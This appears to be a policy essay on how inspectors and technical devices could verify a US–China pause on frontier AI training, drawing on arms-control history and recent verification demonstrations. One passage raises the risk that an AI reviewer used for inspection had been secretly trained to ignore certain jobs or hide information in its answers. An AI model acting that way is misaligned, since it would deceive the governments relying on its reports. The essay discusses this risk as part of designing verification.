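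Harack (2026) argued in *AI Verification*, a Lawfare article, that software could check an agreement without exposing these secrets. Human inspectors notice and remember things unrelated to their task. Programmers can write code that reads the same records an inspector would and keeps only the agreed answer. Both sides can inspect that code "down to the byte" before it runs, which they can't do with a person.

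During a pause, such a program might read a lab's entire job log and report only whether any training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would also have to limit how many questions inspectors can ask. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million (2²⁰), so an inspector who kept changing the threshold could work out the exact size of a lab's largest run.

A bigger limitation is that the program can't check whether the log is complete. People would still have to look behind doors for unlisted racks and ask engineers follow-up questions, and they would see some secrets while doing so. Shih and colleagues similarly treated verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary.

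Harack's proposal relies on confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program works on it, from everyone including the machine's owner. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which code is running. Harack thought confidential computing was probably good enough for commercial secrets but conceded that it wasn't designed to withstand great powers. For state secrets, he proposed stronger hardware and a neutral data center that both sides oversee. A complete system would take a few years.

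### What the demonstrations checked

Harack argued that the method already works, citing a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined (a nonprofit that builds privacy software), the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, described an attempt to test one organization's model on another's questions while hiding the questions from the first organization and the model from the second.

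A researcher first wrote the test using invented stand-ins for the model and the questions. Both organizations reviewed and approved the code, then sent the real files in encrypted form to a protected area on a machine with an Nvidia H100 chip. The test ran there, and only the researcher received the result. Afterward the protected area shut down and its contents were gone.

The demonstration was tiny and used no secret material. GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and the institute's questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest setting up the test and agreeing to run it. The researcher could see the model's entire design, which a real lab would want to hide. The test was a useful rehearsal, but it doesn't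 support Harack's claim that the approach "could be applied at scale today".

A better test came in August 2026, when Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, used the same software to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Both the weights and the questions were real secrets, although Flash-Lite was a small model from an older generation.

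Both demonstrations checked how a finished model answers questions, not what a lab's chips had been doing, which is what inspectors most need to know during a pause. Inspection software would have to handle much larger and messier records. If it ran on many chips at once, it could also leak information through the timing of messages between them, a risk that Trask and colleagues said needed more research.

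The inspectors have secrets to protect as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly. A lab that reads the inspection software before approving it can use what it learns to prepare for the inspection. Harack, Trager and colleagues recommended making the infrastructure transparent and keeping the content of the tests secret. That works for a list of questions put to a model, but it is harder when the test is the program that searches the logs.

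### What each safeguard costs

Until such software is ready, negotiators can limit what human inspectors see, but each limit makes some kind of cheating easier.

Managed access is the best-known approach. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows a host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to substances relevant to the treaty. The host can also ask inspectors to pick only a certain number of buildings to inspect. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden isn't a violation. These inspections have never been used, so nobody knows how well the rules would work against a determined cheat.

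An AI lab could similarly show a job's start time, chip count and power draw while covering its code and settings. Inspectors could still rule out a large training run, but they couldn't judge post-training without seeing the covered datasets and graders. Limiting which rooms inspectors may enter also slows detection. If they may enter a random 10% of the rooms on each visit, they have a 10% chance of entering the one room with a hidden cluster. After twelve visits the chance is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²), provided nobody moves the cluster between visits.

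Using inspectors from neutral states would keep most American methods from reaching Chinese labs and most Chinese methods from reaching American ones, especially if the inspectors had to agree not to work for any AI company for several years afterward. But the United States and China would receive the inspectors' conclusions without most of the evidence, and each would have to decide whether to keep its labs idle based on the findings of people it didn't employ. Neutral states would also struggle to supply 120 specialists who can read frontier training code, and few of these states could ignore pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

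In a supervised reading room, inspectors read code on the host's computers. They can't bring phones or take copies, and the host checks any notes before inspectors take them out. Britain has used a version of this for telecoms equipment since 2010, when Huawei opened a center in Banbury where security-cleared staff examine its products. In 2018 the center's oversight board reported that it couldn't be sure the code the staff examined matched the code running in British networks. An inspector in a reading room at an AI lab would have the same problem, and would also lack tools for comparing thousands of files. Inspectors could also memorize a short, valuable idea.

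AI reviewers could read everything, choose from a short list of agreed answers and then have their memory wiped. If this worked, it would protect secrets better than any of the human arrangements. However, the guarantee Harack described applies to ordinary code, which people can read line by line. Nobody can read an AI model's weights that way, so neither side could be certain that the other hadn't trained the reviewer to ignore a certain kind of job or hide information in its answers. A failed wipe could also reveal far more than any person could remember.

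Wiping the memory also leaves the accuser without evidence when the reviewer reports a violation, which the accused state will deny. The two sides could keep the evidence in a sealed store that opens only with both their keys, but a guilty state would refuse to use its key. The agreement would have to treat that refusal as a violation.

Military sites would almost certainly get separate rules. American law already lets the president refuse a Chemical Weapons Convention inspection that might threaten national security. A complete exemption would ruin a pause, because a government could move its forbidden training to an army base. But a government that refuses an inspection isn't necessarily cheating. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would expose his security services to foreign powers, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues.

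A quota would be safer. Each side could keep, for example, 10,000 H100s at military sites. Inspectors would count the chips and measure power from outside, but would not read any logs. At the rates used earlier, those chips would need about nine and a half months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about three days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The other side would know the size of the risk but not how the chips were used, including whether they had reached that limit. Labs that also have military customers would need to move that work to separate machines before inspections began.

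### The biological visits of the 1990s

American, British and Russian officials tried similar compromises after the Cold War. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a biological weapons program hidden behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. A 1972 convention already banned such weapons but didn't provide for inspections. Kelly (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, describes in detail what followed.

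The two sides took so long to negotiate the terms of the first visits that the Soviets had time to clean up the sites. When an American and British team arrived in January 1991, officials at one institute used false quarantine rules to keep the inspectors out of the plague laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

In September 1992 the US, UK and Russia tried to set firmer terms for the visits. Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, "subject to the need to respect proprietary information", according to the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). The governments left visits to military sites to a working group.

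Both qualifications caused trouble. Two of the four Russian facilities that the Western team visited in 1993 and 1994 shared their locations with other suspicious organizations. Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries and would open neighboring sites only if the visitors gave up visits elsewhere. Proposed rules from 1994 limited each visit to two days. The Western inspectors never got into the military sites.

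Pfizer also feared for its trade secrets when Russian inspectors asked to see two of its facilities in February 1994, and it agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business. But they alarmed the American drug industry, and its reaction contributed to the US government's rejection in 2001 of a draft inspection protocol for the 1972 convention. Confidentiality also limited what the public could learn. In 1999 a British minister, Tony Lloyd, refused to tell Parliament the names of the four Russian sites, citing commercial confidences.

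The process ended in April 1996, when a letter from Russia's foreign minister to the US secretary of state went unanswered. Secrecy was part of the reason, but Kelly also blamed Russia's refusal to give a full account of its program and the difficulty of keeping politicians interested. The visits still confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites and produced evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

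Kelly concluded that managed access had failed because it needs a high level of cooperation. Inspectors who distrust their host will suspect that every covered machine hides a violation. This is a serious concern for a pause between the United States and China, which would need managed access because neither country trusts the other.

The British had a better experience at Evans Medical, a Liverpool company that had packaged anthrax vaccine. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped it handle the Russians' requests, and the company showed that it had done nothing wrong. Governments could give AI labs the same help by mapping the boundaries of each site, agreeing on what to cover and rehearsing a visit with the company's lawyers. They should also settle access to military data centers before signing an agreement, because the three governments that postponed the equivalent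 question in 1992 never resolved it.

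## Replacing inspections with a lasting regime

Choussat and Khoja wrote in AI Frontiers that joint inspection "could be sufficient for many years", but they expected the United States and China to spend those years building better tools. The AI Futures Project also wants better tools, though it disagrees with Choussat and Khoja about how soon the tools are needed.

### How long could inspectors manage alone?

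The AI Futures Project calls a simple pause a stopgap, meaning that it would lift the ban on improving models once other measures let labs resume training. It has few objections to inspectors, and thinks embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough for an American pause. Such a pause would probably be short, so inspections would only have to work for about a year. The group puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, since it would have less to copy.

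Because an international pause could last years or even decades, the group wants hardware such as network taps "relatively quickly". A state can tamper with equipment in the supply chain as well as falsify logs, as a company could. If a pause began without preparation, the group thought each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while, whereas Choussat and Khoja would send in inspectors and leave the chips running.

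Part of the difference is what would keep each side in the agreement. Choussat and Khoja argued that it could last without goodwill, because each government wants to know what the other is doing and could punish the other for refusing access. If one side revoked access, the other could restrict its chip supplies, sabotage key suppliers or secretly corrupt its training data. But these threats work best against a country that depends on foreign chips, so they will become less effective against China as it makes more of its own. They could also start the conflict that the pause was meant to prevent.

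The two groups disagree about secrecy less than one might expect. Choussat and Khoja think rivals can steal most secrets anyway, and the AI Futures Project would have both countries publish their research. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) summarized the idea as letting everyone see, to a first approximation, whatever any AI researcher can see. If research is already public, inspectors have little left to leak. The people who most need technical checks soon are those who reject both positions and think training methods are worth protecting.

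How long inspections are needed also depends on the rules they enforce. Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to enforce detailed limits on post-training and automated research, which requires human judgment that no device can supply. A ban on all training would be much easier to enforce with devices. Inspections lasting "many years" are therefore most plausible for rules that devices can't enforce, which are also the rules that inspectors enforce least reliably.

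### More chips and better methods

Inspections would become less reliable over time even if the inspectors stayed just as good.

Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and about 340 million after a two-year pause (50 × 2.6²), an increase of 290 million. A pause would probably slow this growth, because labs would order fewer chips for training. But even if manufacturers kept selling only about 30 million H100-equivalents a year, as in 2026, the total would reach 110 million after two years.

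Training methods would probably keep improving too, though more slowly than before, because so much research needs few chips. The table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical lab with 100,000 chips, whose records account for 97% of its accelerator-hours. The lab is assumed to grow as fast as the world total.

| | Start of the pause | After two years, same methods | After two years, methods twice as efficient each year |
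|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the lab | 100,000 | 676,000 | 676,000 |
| Unexplained accelerator-hours per month | 2.2 million | 14.6 million | 14.6 million |
| Time to match a run of 10²⁶ operations at the start of the pause, using only those hours | 32 months | Just under 5 months | About 5 weeks |

The inspectors would have to account for about 99.9% of the hours to get back to 32 months. A fixed limit on training runs has the same problem, so negotiators should schedule reductions in the limit from the start.

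Better methods would also help anyone with hidden chips, but the number of hidden chips needn't grow as fast as the total number of chips. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, but not chips that disappeared before the agreement.

People disagree about how fast AI methods would improve during a pause. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, one reader objected that regulating giant clusters might not prevent extinction, because researchers could still find and publish an algorithm that works on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a pause would slow research a great deal, but the other 10% would still build up, mostly where inspectors can't see it.

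### If the agreement collapses

Chips that serve customers during a pause could go back to training as soon as it ended. The AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder". The example lab would need about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations at the start of the pause, but only a little over four days after two years of growth. Every lab would know that the others were in the same position, which would give it a strong reason to rush.

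According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI 2040 scenario's own analysis gives its agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, or one chance in eight over a two-year pause. The scenario's agreement also includes technical verification, so one that relied on inspectors alone would presumably be more fragile.

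The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could defend them for long. If the agreement failed, each would destroy its chips before the other could seize them. Both countries would then fall back on smaller stocks of chips agreed in advance.

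Congress seems unlikely to pay for data centers on China's border so that Americans could destroy them. A cap on chip production would be simpler. One participant in the discussion, who had worked on the scenario, preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and guessed that in many cases these alone could gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project wants more chips because governments can guard hardware more easily than ideas, and because labs with plenty of compute can use safer but less efficient training methods. That argument assumes that someone can verify how the extra chips are used. As long as inspectors are the only check, every new chip adds to their work, so a cap looks safer.

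### Leaks, tired inspectors and refusals

Leaked secrets also accumulate, since a rival that learns a training method can't be made to forget it. The damage would grow fastest in the first year, when inspectors saw methods that labs had spent years developing. If research then slowed, inspectors would have less to learn. If it didn't, they would keep passing on new methods, but the pause would already be failing.

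Inspectors would become less effective over time. Someone who left OpenAI to become an inspector knows how OpenAI trained models in the year they left, so they would understand fewer of the records each year. People also grow reluctant to accuse those they work alongside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to a different plant after at most seven years to keep them objective. AI labs change faster than power plants, so two years might be a better limit. But a new inspector doesn't know what is normal at a lab and will miss oddities that an experienced one would notice.

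Inspections can also stop for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. They suspended the visits in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and they never did. American satellites could still watch Russian missile silos, but because satellites can't observe a training run, a pause that depended on inspectors would lose most of its evidence of compliance when they left.

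A government can cut off a network tap too. But the loss is obvious within seconds, and an agreement can require the chips it monitors to shut down automatically, whereas a dispute over an inspector's visa can last for months while the chips keep running.

### Inference first, then training

*AI 2040* describes a scenario in which a 2029 deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Cotra described the plan as starting as a crude, rushed stopgap and growing into a mature regime. Technical verification would come in two stages. Data centers would first have to prove that they were only doing inference. Once better tools existed, some could train models under agreed restrictions.

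This order makes sense because a ban on training is easier to verify than rules that allow some of it. Under a ban, auditors can rerun inference with one fixed set of weights. If some training is allowed, the weights change constantly during it, and auditors have to establish that each change came from permitted work.

They could do that by extending recomputation to training. The lab would declare its code, data and starting weights in advance and save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Auditors would pick a few intervals at random, rerun them on machines they trust and check whether the results match the saved weights. Rerunning 1% of a 10²⁶-operation training run would take 10²⁴, or about a month on 1,000 H100s. That is affordable, but the lab would need its fast cables back, so limited bandwidth could no longer serve as a second safeguard.

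Even a perfect rerun would show only that the lab had followed its declared plan. If the plan included the 200,000 programming tasks described earlier, someone would still have to decide whether training on them counted as safety work. Amodo therefore treats inference-only use and training on agreed code and data as separate claims that need different tools to verify.

The first stage would also restore computing power lost in a hurried pause. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) expected that governments agreeing to a training pause now would have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check on each other. With working verification tools, operators could switch the data centers back on. That gives companies losing money on idle chips a better reason to pay for the tools than any concern about inspectors.

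### Should everything depend on inference-only verification?

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (December 1, 2026), Lui warned against placing all or most technical and political bets on this first stage. She did not call it useless or argue for rushing into training verification. She acknowledged that verifying training is arguably harder, but said it would allow some training to continue.

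There are good reasons to share her caution. If governments have only inference-only tools, they can verify a complete halt to training and very little else. That halt would also stop safety training and narrow medical models. As these losses grew, governments that wanted to relax the rules slightly would be unable to verify compliance with the looser rules, and might abandon the rules altogether. The line between training and inference could also blur. Some future models may keep learning while they serve customers, and companies would then have a strong incentive to call that inference.

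The main reply is that inference-only verification is the quickest technical option, and speed matters if the political will for a pause appears suddenly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimated that measures such as frequent memory wipes might take around a year to implement. Developers might then need at least another year to find training methods that get around them, unless AI systems sped up the research. That would give governments about two years to develop something better. This is a reasonable case for starting with inference-only verification, but it also supports Lui's argument, because the second year is wasted if nobody has been working on training verification.

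Progress on verifying inference has recently been fast. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a response came from a particular model. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes which model it will use. An auditor can then check the proof for each response instead of rerunning the work.

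Proving an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as generating it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. But auditors only need proofs for a random sample. At the higher figure, proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 1% to the cost of serving customers. As recently as that summer, people working on verification had been planning for overheads of about a million times, which would have made proving the same sample cost about a hundred times as much as the service itself.

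A proof of this kind shows where an answer came from but not that the chips did nothing else that day, so auditors would still need to account for the remaining accelerator-hours.

### A handover, task by task

An agreement should replace inspectors task by task, because some technical checks will be ready years before others. Inspectors should give up a task only after a technical check has done it successfully alongside them. The thresholds and periods below are suggestions, and negotiators could reasonably choose others.

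| What inspectors do | What would take over | Test it must pass | Time both run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search job logs for large training runs | Bandwidth limiters on every group of chips | Expert attackers can't train across groups at more than 1% of normal speed | 6 months |
| Check that customers are getting answers from approved models | Network taps, with recomputation or cryptographic proofs | It catches all of 299 planted false records | 6 months |
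| Account for accelerator-hours | The inspectorate's own power meters, compared with the verified work | No more than 1% of hours unexplained in any month | 12 months |
| Walk through data centers | Seals, cameras and entry records | It catches all of 29 attempts to move a chip, add a cable or remove a disk | 12 months |
| Judge post-training and research | Nothing so far | None | Inspectors stay |

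The numbers of planted violations come from the same sampling formula as before. A check that missed 1% of violations would have only a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row. Physical tests take much longer to stage, so they use fewer planted violations, and 29 catches in a row are enough to make a miss rate above 10% unlikely.

Today's methods would fail some of these tests. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, a limit of 1 MB/s would still have let attackers train at about 5% of normal speed with the method that uses the least bandwidth. The robust audits that Larsen and Dean proposed would leave an error of about 6%, which at the lab with 100,000 chips could hide six training runs a month, each at the draft treaty's limit.

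The handover of each task could follow these steps:

1. Both governments agree on the device's design and on the test, before either knows how well the device performs.
2. The manufacturer makes twice as many devices as the sites need. Each side picks some at random and takes them apart to look for spyware or sabotage.
3. Technicians install the rest at a few data centers with older chips. Inspectors carry on as before, and only their findings count.
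4. Teams from both countries attack the device. If it passes the test, the agreed period of running both together begins.
5. At the end of that period, inspectors stop doing the task every day but repeat it without warning at a random fifth of the sites each month.
6. Other data centers follow in groups. Inspectors keep the right to resume the task anywhere without new negotiations.

Running inspections and the device together for six months gives the device time to go through software updates, power cuts and a change of approved model. It also shows how often the device raises false alarms, which an attack test can't measure.

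If a check fails before the handover, the inspectors keep the task while the engineers try again, and the main drawback is more months of inspection. A failure after the handover is more serious. If one device stops working, the operator should have a few hours to fix it before having to switch off the chips behind it. If somebody finds a way to defeat the design, every site that uses it has to return to inspection at once. The inspectorate therefore can't dismiss its 300 or so data center inspectors as soon as the devices work, but it could train most of them as a reserve. Using two designs from separate teams would also reduce the chance that one flaw affects every site.

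A device that passes its test in 2027 may fail it in 2029, because training methods will have changed. Both governments should therefore repeat the attacks about every six months, using the best methods known at the time.

### An expiry date

Either government could refuse to accept that a device has passed, to keep its inspectors inside the other's labs. A domestic inspectorate also has reasons to delay, since if inspections ended, its staff would lose their jobs and the government could no longer see inside some very powerful companies.

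To help keep whole-lab inspections temporary, inspectors' access to code, messages and staff could expire after two years unless both governments renewed it, for no more than a year at a time. Inspectors would keep the right to count chips, read power meters and visit suspect sites, because these checks expose much less and a technical regime needs them too. Any inspection task without a working replacement would need an explicit renewal, with the test results published so that legislators could see why.

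An expiry date alone is weak protection against temporary inspections becoming permanent. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. It might work better to require that, when inspectors' access expires, any chips without either an inspector or an approved device be shut off. Labs would have a strong interest in finishing the devices on time, although they would also lobby hard for a weaker approval test.

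A lab that knew the end date could also spend the last months of inspections preparing datasets and code for a huge training run on the first day without inspectors. The pause should therefore not end on the same day as the inspectors' access. IFP suggested conditional restrictions that would apply when automated AI research crosses thresholds for severe risk. Governments could likewise set conditions for lifting a pause, such as working checks on training and evidence that the next models would be safe, instead of picking a date years ahead.

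### Work that stays with people

The AI Futures Project's preferred end point for American regulation would permanently place several independent assessors in the labs, with the same access as employees. They would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, three companies would each average about a 1% risk per month. A company could train more capable models if it made a strong enough case for their safety. Inspectors would therefore move from enforcing a halt to judging risk, which is harder. The group conceded that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a hostile government could use a subjective system to punish a company it disliked.

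An international regime built on devices would still need people. An American and a Chinese technician would have to install each device together, check that no cable bypasses it and close the seals. They would also have to return often, because each chip replacement would mean opening a sealed rack with a witness present. A data center that replaced 5% of its 100,000 chips every year would need about 14 replacements a day.

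Devices also can't find a data center that nobody has declared. When a satellite image or an unexplained power line might indicate one, someone has to go to the building within a day or two and insist on going in. When the meters show more power use than the declared work can explain, someone has to ask the engineers who were on shift what happened.
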